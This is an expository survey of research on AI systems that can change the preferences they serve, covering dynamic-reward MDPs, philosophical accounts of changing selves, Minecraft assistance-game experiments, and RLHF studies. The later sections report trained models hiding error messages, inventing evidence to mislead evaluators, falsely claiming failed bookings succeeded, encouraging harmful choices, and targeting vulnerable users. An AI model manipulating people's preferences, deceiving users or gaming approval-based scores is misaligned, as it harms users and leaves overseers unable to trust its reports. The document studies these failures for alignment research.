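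The robot in this game influences what the woman believes about herself, but θ still determines its score, so the robot has no incentive to steer. That conclusion assumes that tea's value to her was fixed from the start. If she comes to like tea only because the robot keeps serving it, the robot has created the preference that it then satisfies. Her requests can look the same whether she acquired a taste for tea or slowly discovered that she already liked it, since in both cases they shift to tea after enough cups.

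### Dynamic-reward MDPs

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model preferences that an AI can change. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, has these parts:

- S, the set of world states s;
- Θ, the possible values of the reward parameter θ;
- A, the actions open to the AI;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together;
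- R_θ(s, a, s′), a reward function for each θ in Θ.

Unlike in CIRL, the transition function changes θ as well as the state, and the AI's action can affect how θ changes. Each R_θ can evaluate any step, including steps that happen while the person has a different θ. So a person can have a view now about how an AI should treat them after they have changed.

Carroll and colleagues let θ include anything in a person's mind that affects their evaluations, such as beliefs and moods, because methods that infer rewards from behaviour don't separate these things. Such methods treat a person who has discovered that they like tea the same as one whose taste has changed. Designers could model beliefs separately, but they would then have to decide which changes count as changes of belief.

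The analysis assumes that the AI knows all the reward functions and how each action will affect θ, so any remaining problem can't come from uncertainty or from a wrong model of the human.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy π maximises E_π[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] for every θ that the person could come to have. In the main example, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100.

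If Bob's θ at each step scores that step, influencing him throughout H steps earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and leaving him alone earns 10H. Over two steps, influence earns 0 and restraint earns 20. Over three, influence earns 100 and restraint earns 30. For any horizon longer than two, the AI does best to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist at once and keep him one. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Whose evaluation scores the steps | Always influence Bob | Never influence Bob |
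|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob in his natural state | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 1,000 | −1,000 |

A defender of scoring each step by the current θ could accept this result. If the numbers are right, Bob gains more than he loses, and if the change were terrible for him, he would have rated it lower than −100. Over ten steps, a rating below −800 would be enough to stop the AI. But if the conspiracy-theorist Bob learned of this, he could raise his own ratings, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two could answer each other with more extreme ratings indefinitely. Adding up the scores assumes that the two Bobs share a scale, which the formalism doesn't provide.

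Carroll and colleagues prove that this result holds beyond this example, for problems with finitely many states and two possible θs, where influence is irreversible and its effects are certain. If the person's average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough horizon the AI does best by causing the change. Stuart Russell likewise warned in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine whose job is to satisfy people's future preferences has a reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

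### Scoring by the first preference

One remedy is to score every step by the person's initial θ. If Bob begins in his natural state, the AI then leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he later returned to his natural state by chance and asked it to stop, it would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, because only his initial evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again periodically may not help, because by then he may repeat the preference that the AI has maintained.

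Scoring by the first θ can also lead an AI to change the person's preferences. In a case that Carroll and colleagues call the *writer's curse*, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates it at −10 per step. But the original, ambitious Derek approves of every step spent as a poet, so an assistant that scores by his preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there. It would do the same if the new Derek's rating were −10,000, because it ignores his later evaluations.

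The assistant isn't trying to make Derek unhappy, and his new θ doesn't count toward its score. Carroll and colleagues deliberately define influence broadly enough to include such side effects. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes θ develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. The formal test of motive in *Agent Incentives*, described earlier, excludes such side effects.

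### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose evaluations count. The table gives the optimal behaviour under each when Bob starts in his natural state. The last column covers a third example, in which clickbait briefly pleases a user but leaves them disillusioned with later recommendations.

| Objective | How it scores the steps | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
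| Real-time reward | By θ at each step | Influences him | Leaves him alone | Only at the last step |
| Final reward | By θ at the end | Influences him | Pushes him until the last step | Never |
| Initial reward | By θ at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Always |
| Natural shifts | By the θs the person would probably have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Always |
| Constrained real-time | By θ at each step, but θ must develop as it would without the AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Never |
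| Myopic | By the current θ, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Until the user is disillusioned |
| Privileged | By one θ that the designer selects | Depends on the θ | Depends on the θ | Depends on the θ |
| ParetoUD | By every reachable θ separately | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Never |

Final reward is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. However, it gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate people, since their earlier objections don't count. In Bob's case, it favours influence even over a single step. Natural shifts avoids locking people into their first preferences, but Derek would have had the ambitious θ without the AI, so he still ends up as an unhappy poet. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right θ, but the question at issue is which θ is right.

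ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable θ. Among those policies, it selects one that no other can beat under one θ without doing worse under another. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor now, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. In Bob's case, any influence makes things worse by his natural evaluation, so the AI does nothing.

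Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. ParetoUD often permits only inaction. The constrained objective rules out the change that a person wants from a therapist or a teacher. A short horizon removes plans that take time to work, but it also hides delayed harm, as in the clickbait example. These simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The researchers acknowledge that some of their verdicts about which influence is undesirable are their own moral judgements. They also note that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of what is best for someone who changes.

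Existing training methods implicitly make this kind of choice. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that maximise engagement over time come closest to optimising real-time reward. Inverse reinforcement learning comes closest to optimising initial reward, provided that giving demonstrations doesn't change the person. Training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers resembles optimising final reward if each word counts as a step, and myopic reward if each answer counts as a step. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions about who gives the feedback and when.

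One of their arguments suggests that no formula of this type could settle every case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's ratings are the same, with conspiracy theories changing him as the nudge changes Diana. Someone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone can't get both answers from a rule that uses only these numbers. The cases differ in ways the numbers don't capture, such as whether the new state rests on false beliefs.

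### Putting θ into the state

A changing reward can be made to look fixed by including θ in the state. A single reward function over the pairs (s, θ) stays the same even when θ changes. Carroll and colleagues prove that a fixed reward function can always be built this way, by expanding the state, once the designer has a rule for scoring complete histories. In the construction, each state records everything that has happened so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of the whole history.

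But the designer has to choose the rule first. The most natural choice is to reward the agent using R_θ for whichever θ is in the current state. This is real-time reward, and an agent maximizing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Using the first θ recorded in the state gives initial reward, which leads to lock-in. Both rules are fixed functions of the enlarged state, but they lead the agent to treat Bob differently.

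The same applies to the argument about steering. Suppose nature draws a hidden parameter φ that determines how Bob's evaluations at different times should count, and the assistant has to infer it. If the assistant can't affect φ, all three premises hold for φ, and the assistant gains nothing by distorting evidence about φ. But if it correctly concludes that φ evaluates each step by the current θ, it will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Armstrong's compound reward, which assigned different preferences to manipulated and unmanipulated people, was fixed in the same sense.

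### Past and future selves

Philosophers ask the same question about a person choosing for themselves. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which the person always acted to best coordinate and satisfy their past, present and future desires. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), from which Carroll and colleagues adapted the writer's curse, casts doubt on whether past desires should count.

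Parfit imagines having wanted above all, when young, to be a poet, and no longer wanting it. People want many things only on the condition that they still want them when the time comes. If someone stops wanting coffee, the earlier desire gives nobody a reason to make them a cup. But the young man wanted to be a poet whether or not he would still want it later. Even so, it is hard to believe that the older man has a reason to write poems he doesn't care about. If he has none, a rational person doesn't have to give equal weight to desires from every part of life.

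Another of Parfit's cases makes it harder to dismiss a person's past values. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. In middle age he does, and asks her to consent. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it. An assistant in her place would refuse if it served his first θ and consent if it served his current one.

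Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers choices that change the chooser's values. In one example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work suits her present values fairly well. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but she expects it to make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones.

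One response is that Aneri's values don't really change. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays values pleasure throughout, and only its source varies. Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream. But Aneri's constant value would have to be something like getting what she prefers at the time. She would then have to join the police for a very slight gain, however much it changed her. Pettigrew objects that this ignores her present values completely. The same objection applies to scoring Bob by his current θ.

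Pettigrew's own solution separates *local* utilities, which record what a person values at one time, from the *global* utilities they should use to decide. A global utility is a weighted average of the local utilities of all the selves in a possible life. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, applies this to the question of when a government may nudge someone into a choice that will change their values. The nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after. Here are two cases of someone deciding whether to adopt a child, with three quarters of the weight on the present self:

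| | Happy parent: child-free | Happy parent: adopts | Unhappy parent: child-free | Unhappy parent: adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local utility before the choice | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| Local utility after adopting | 4 | 128 | 8 | 12 |
| Global utility before the choice | 12 | 38 | 120 | 99 |

A person who stays child-free keeps their original values, so the global utility of that life is 12 in the happy case and 120 in the unhappy one. The test allows the nudge towards happy parenthood, although the person doesn't want it beforehand, and forbids the nudge towards unhappy parenthood.

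ParetoUD gives the opposite answers. It forbids the happy nudge because the person initially prefers to stay child-free. It requires the unhappy nudge because every self ranks adopting above staying child-free, by 128 to 120 beforehand and by 12 to 8 afterwards. The AI would take someone from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12, and ParetoUD would count this as unambiguously desirable because it never compares one self's utilities with another's.

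In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) argues that how a person would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what they prudentially ought to do. On that view, if someone stays child-free, the 128 they give to parenthood doesn't count in favour of becoming a parent.

Pettigrew's test has the opposite weakness, because it favors influence that produces intense preferences. In the happy case, it allows the nudge as long as the future self gets more than one thirtieth of the weight, because that self values parenthood so highly. In Bob's case, over ten steps and with three quarters of the weight on his present self, influence is worth 0.75 × (−1,000) + 0.25 × 1,000 = −500, against 100 for leaving him alone, so the test forbids it. If the AI could make him four times as enthusiastic about conspiracy theories, influence would be worth −750 + 1,000 = 250, and the test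 would allow it.

Pettigrew's account has some defences, since a person owes no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent and may give little weight to one they don't recognise as themselves. But people often haven't decided on their weights, which can also be hard for someone else to discover. An assistant would have to infer the weights as well as the utilities.

### Higher-order preferences as the fixed θ

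People also have preferences about their preferences. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but would like to value frivolity a little more. If such higher-order preferences are stable, a designer could use them as the fixed θ. The assistant could then change Giang's tastes in the direction he wants. It would have no more reason to manipulate its evidence about that direction than an ordinary assistant has with a fixed reward.

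Pettigrew objects that higher-order preferences often change along with ordinary ones. Someone who doesn't want children may also be glad not to want them, and after becoming a parent may be equally glad of the new preference. Bob's case is similar, because one act of influence reverses both his taste and his view about changing it. In his natural state, he doesn't want the AI to show him conspiracy theories even when he would enjoy them, which is already a preference about being influenced. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he wants the AI to influence him even when he would object.

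A designer could instead use the higher-order preferences that the person had before meeting the assistant. The assistant can't alter those, so the premise holds again, but the person is then bound by their earlier views about change. Those views leave more room for a change of mind if they restrict how preferences change rather than what they become. The woman in the kitchen can still come to prefer tea if she once said "don't change my tastes without telling me", but not if she said "keep me a coffee drinker".

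Russell makes a similar distinction in *Human Compatible*. Someone who wishes they wanted less cake already prefers a future with less cake, and mostly needs help acting on that preference. Russell therefore considers people's preferences about the processes that change them, such as travel, debate and reflection, and favours processes that the person doesn't expect to push them in any particular direction.

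This resembles Armstrong's rule that no action should change the expected values, but it applies to the person's own preferences instead of the machine's beliefs about them. It is weaker when the machine predicts better than the person. The woman may agree to a month of open-minded debate without expecting her preference to shift either way, while an assistant that knows her well can choose the debates that will move her towards tea.

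People have views about such influence, but not all of them raise the issue. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, while others feared bias but disagreed about which way it would lean. A designer therefore couldn't assume that everyone has the same higher-order preference.

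*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A designer could give more weight to someone's later decisions if they reflect a view the person has now thought through, but should use a method that tolerates noise if the person's answers merely fluctuate. Both remedies require knowing why the answers changed, which may not be clear from the answers alone.

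Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the aim of avoiding influence, because they consider it unavoidable. They propose five "meta-preferences", which mostly work as limits on what an AI may do while it tries to improve a person's well-being:

- It should not cause lasting conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse the course of events when they look back at the end.
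- Their preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- Factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences should not be expected to grow.
- The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on factual error depends on whether the conspiracy theories are true, which Bob's numbers left out. If they are false, the limit forbids the AI to spread them but still lets it nudge Diana. The test of endorsement does not protect Bob in this way, because he would be judging the change after becoming a conspiracy theorist. The limit on factual error also does not help Derek, who may know exactly how unhappy poetry will make him.

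The formula for the limit on influence is flawed because it measures only the distance between the average θ under the AI's policy and the average θ under the baseline. Suppose people would stay at 0 on some scale without the AI, and the AI pushes each person to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average stays at 0, so the measured influence is zero even though the AI has changed everyone. Unriggable learning processes had the same weakness because they also constrained only an average. Comparing whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues do when they define influence, would detect the change.

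Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline and the size of each limit. They accept that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing course includes addiction or violence, because respecting that course could preserve the harm. In those cases, they say, designers need further normative commitments about which changes count as improvements.

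## What trained systems show

The argument that a fixed latent reward prevents steering is about an agent that computes exact probabilities and then picks the best policy. Trained neural networks only approximate both steps, and training them requires a score for every attempt. Experiments so far show little about whether the argument still holds under this approximation, but much more about what happens when the score comes from people's approval.

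### A trained assistant in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants for the Minecraft game described earlier, in which only the human can see the plan of a house. The two players build on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and each has more than 20,000 possible actions. The houses come from an earlier study in which people built whatever they liked, and the researchers held some back for testing.

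The first assistant was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that shifts a policy towards actions that have led to more reward. A simulated human building alone completed 70.8% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the PPO assistant, the figures were nearly the same, at 71.6% and 203, because the assistant had learned to build almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the plan loses points for most of the blocks it places, so early in training it most easily learns to leave the blocks alone.

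To make the reward less noisy, the researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and it built slightly more. But they warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. The shared reward was meant to exclude that motive.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the plan from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

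- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions looks;
- the total reward to expect from here on;
- the probability of each block type at each place in the human's plan, which is its belief about θ;
- the probability of each action the human might take next.

To evaluate a move, the search samples a likely human response, computes the new state of the grid, averages the reward over the plans the assistant considers possible, and continues from there. During training, the simulator samples the plan, so it can use that plan to correct the network's belief directly.

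With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the human needed only 158 actions. The best version of PPO built about 7%. The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with assistants that learn by imitation, using a more realistic simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
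| Imitates simulated builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

To find a more realistic human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people and tested eight models against them. One model, which was close to Boltzmann-rational, learned to earn reward while acting somewhat randomly. It predicted people's moves worst and completed 99% of a house in ten minutes, while people completed 80%. Models that only imitated people predicted moves well, but small errors accumulated and the models built too slowly. The researchers chose a mixture that searches for rewarding moves but favours those that people tend to make. Assistants trained with purely reward-seeking human models performed worst, which is a reason for caution about Boltzmann rationality, the human model that theorists use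 most.

Sixteen people each built one house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also placed and broke fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero helped real people even though they differ from the simulated human, so it can tolerate some error in its human model, at least in a game where a wrong block subtracts one point and anyone can remove it.

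### Whether these experiments test for deception

Laidlaw and colleagues state that assistance games remove incentives for deception. This follows from the definition of the game, and their experiments don't test it. The experiments measured progress on the house and how helpful people found the assistant. The assistant also has little to deceive anyone about in this game, because the human can see both the plan and the blocks, the assistant can't send messages, and the human's opinion of the assistant doesn't affect the score.

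Training satisfies the first two premises of the argument. The assistant can't change the plan, and the simulator scores every block against it. The simulator can do this only because it has access to the plan. No such scorer is available for a real person's wishes, so the protection depends on simulated people whose goals the designer has written down.

The third premise, that the assistant uses one model to predict and interpret the human, holds only approximately, because AssistanceZero has separate outputs for the human's next action and the plan. Both learn from the same simulated games, which makes them more likely to agree. But one output could predict that the human will extend any wall the assistant starts, while the other treats an extended wall as strong evidence that the plan contains a long one. The search would then predict that starting a wall anywhere leads to a run of correct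 blocks. This is a small-scale version of the fault in Jessica Taylor's two-model agent. The mistake would lower the real score during training, which should keep it rare in situations that the training covers.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a chatbot this way. The hidden θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human who has that task, and another would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated human would still score badly with the judge. In coding, θ could be a set of tests that the human can't see, so the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the human hasn't noticed.

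This works as long as the judge is reliable. If the judge reads only the conversation, an assistant can raise its score by describing its work convincingly, so the score again depends on something the assistant can manipulate. Tests that run the code are harder to fool. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how slightly corrupted training data can also give a judge a hidden bias that affects its later verdicts.

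### Guarantees and the humans they assume

Two theoretical papers from 2026 prove that assistants can learn or compute good policies efficiently, but both need a very cooperative human.

In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented at ICML, the assistant doesn't need a belief about θ. It keeps a separate learning program for each action the human might take, and each program learns from past rewards which response works best. The researchers prove that the human and assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies chosen with hindsight, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

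Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that lets the human name a policy for the assistant through actions, the total shortfall grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

The human has to follow a set algorithm too. In the general version, the human plans from the past values of θ, changes plan rarely, and ignores what the assistant has done, so the assistant can't manipulate the human. Unlike the assistant in this game, a real one would usually have to learn each round's reward from what people say about its work. The theorem doesn't cover an assistant that can influence what they say.

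Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that the human signals on purpose. Their assistant first models a human who acts alone, then a naive robot that expects such a human, and then a second human who chooses moves by predicting the naive robot's response. It interprets the real human's moves as if this second human had made them. They prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling. A computer can check both conditions quickly.

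The proof applies to a human who makes almost no mistakes, which can be a demanding condition under Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulas. In their two-shape example, suppose the assistant gives the first shape a probability of only 1%, and the human imagines a naive robot with β = 1. That robot would complete the second shape 87% of the time if the human places a block at the side, and 88% if the human places it on top, so a human who wants the second shape has very little reason to prefer the top. The human's β would have to be above about 270 for a side placement to convince the assistant that the human wants the first shape, compared with 2 for the half-asleep woman in the kitchen. If the assistant wrongly assumes that the human signals perfectly, someone who wants the second shape but puts a block at the side without thinking gets the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested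 the method on this example by computation, without human users.

### When approval is the score

The premise that the true θ determines the score does not hold in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score comes from a reward model fitted to people's judgements or, in some versions, directly from their reactions.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, examine what happens when people rate work they can only partly see. In their main example, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose installations succeed half the time. To the user, a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with an error message −5, and a failure with the message hidden −6, because it takes longer to discover. On average, showing errors is then worth 0.5 and hiding them 0.

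A user who finds nothing in the log may think it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure (−6) or never tried (0). She then rates the empty log at −3, higher than a visible failure. By her ratings, hiding errors averages ½ × 6 − ½ × 3 = 1.5 and showing them averages 0.5, so training on her ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. If she knew that the assistant always tries, she would rate an empty log at −6, and hiding errors would average 0, less than showing them. In a similar example from Emmons and colleagues, where the true reward determined the score, the optimal assistant switched logging on.

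Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy looks better to the human while making the human overestimate it more. They also define *overjustification*, in which an assistant accepts a real loss so that the human will underestimate it less. For example, it might print a long log that a sceptical user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work. They compare a policy that is best by the feedback but not in truth with a truly optimal policy that the feedback doesn't rank as best. They prove that if what the human sees is a fixed function of what happened, the first policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the second.

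Part of the trouble is that the standard method wrongly assumes people see everything. In four toy settings, a learner with this assumption never found the best policy. A learner that knew exactly what the simulated human believed and could see found the best policy in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because the human's choices didn't contain enough information to identify the right reward.

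Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on human evaluators. They trained one model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and another to write short programs. They scored the answers with two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and one from votes on a public chatbot-ranking site. They scored the programs by whether they passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

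| Task and source of the score | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence, and one evaluator cited its made-up statistics as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Three minutes is little time for such a long passage, though, and people with more time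 might accept fewer wrong answers.

The model exploited mistakes that the score shared with human judgement. It wasn't steering its own learning, because the researchers had fixed the score before training began.

Wen and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of the premise about the score. They repeated the training on the same tasks, but rewarded the models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test, instead of for apparent quality. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased far less than it had under the original reward. But these models had no hidden preference to infer, and the researchers already knew the right answer to every training question. The score also didn't measure the quality of the explanations, which became so unconvincing that evaluators often chose "unsure".

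Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used users' reactions as the score and kept collecting new ones. In each round, a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to simulated users who gave it a thumbs up or down. Training then made the replies with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely, and the next round began. The researchers tried four kinds of conversation:

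- Users who were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, asked for support, and the model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to say that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
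- Users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with even extreme views.

This behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model was almost entirely well behaved at first. It doesn't require a plan to manipulate anyone, because training reinforces whatever earned approval. The smoking conversations may also break the premise that the assistant can't change what the person wants. In the simulation, users who took the model's advice enjoyed the experience and then rated the model more highly. The researchers acknowledge that this part is unrealistic.

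They also made only some users vulnerable and put hints about this in each user's background. When just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Adding safety training data, even as three quarters of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking.

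All the users in these experiments were language models. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result makes the danger plausible even if most real users would not reward such behaviour. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, which should give the model more scope to influence users. Harm didn't increase much, but training became unstable, so this is weak evidence that longer planning is safe.

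### Results from 2025 and 2026

A similar problem has appeared in a public product, OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The paper also cites research finding that human raters tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives conditions under which such a preference biases the learned reward and then the model's behaviour.

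One remedy is to have people judge advice by its consequences. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators rated advice after seeing a simulation of what would follow from it. Across three simulated advice tasks and experiments with people, training on these ratings gave users better results than training on immediate reactions, and users remained satisfied. The system is still scored on people's approval, but that approval follows the outcome more closely. The method depends on an accurate simulation, and *RLHS* predicts that simple simulations will fail where consequences are complicated or take a long time to appear.

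Developers are also starting to train chatbots over whole conversations with simulated users, which brings the set-up closer to an assistance game. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) presents the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects a trained assistant's ability to work with people. According to the paper, most developers still use a language model merely instructed to play a user. The simulator is in effect the human model, and Laidlaw and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of human model matters a great deal.

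These systems need not score the assistant by the user's hidden goal. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares small assistants trained on the simulated user's own satisfaction with ones trained on the verdict of a separate judge that saw the conversation so far. The assistants trained on satisfaction met more of the requirements on a separate checklist, and training them took much less computation. Developers therefore have a practical reason to use satisfaction as the score, although Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit that kind of score. The checklist measured the quality of the answers, so an improvement on it doesn't rule out manipulation.

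None of these studies measures steering in an assistance-game learner and a feedback-trained one on the same task. Laidlaw and colleagues left out full training on human feedback because it is hard to judge whether a single step left or right in Minecraft is helpful. Wen and colleagues changed the score but gave the model no preference to infer. The earlier grid-world experiment with two parents compared two learning rules on one task, but the learner could influence the answer only by choosing whom to ask.

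The booking conversations would suit such a comparison. Each simulated user could have a hidden preference between two trips, one much easier to book than the other. One assistant would learn from the users' ratings, and the other from whether it booked the trip the user wanted. Researchers could then count how often each assistant asks leading questions that favour the easier trip and how often it lies about a booking.
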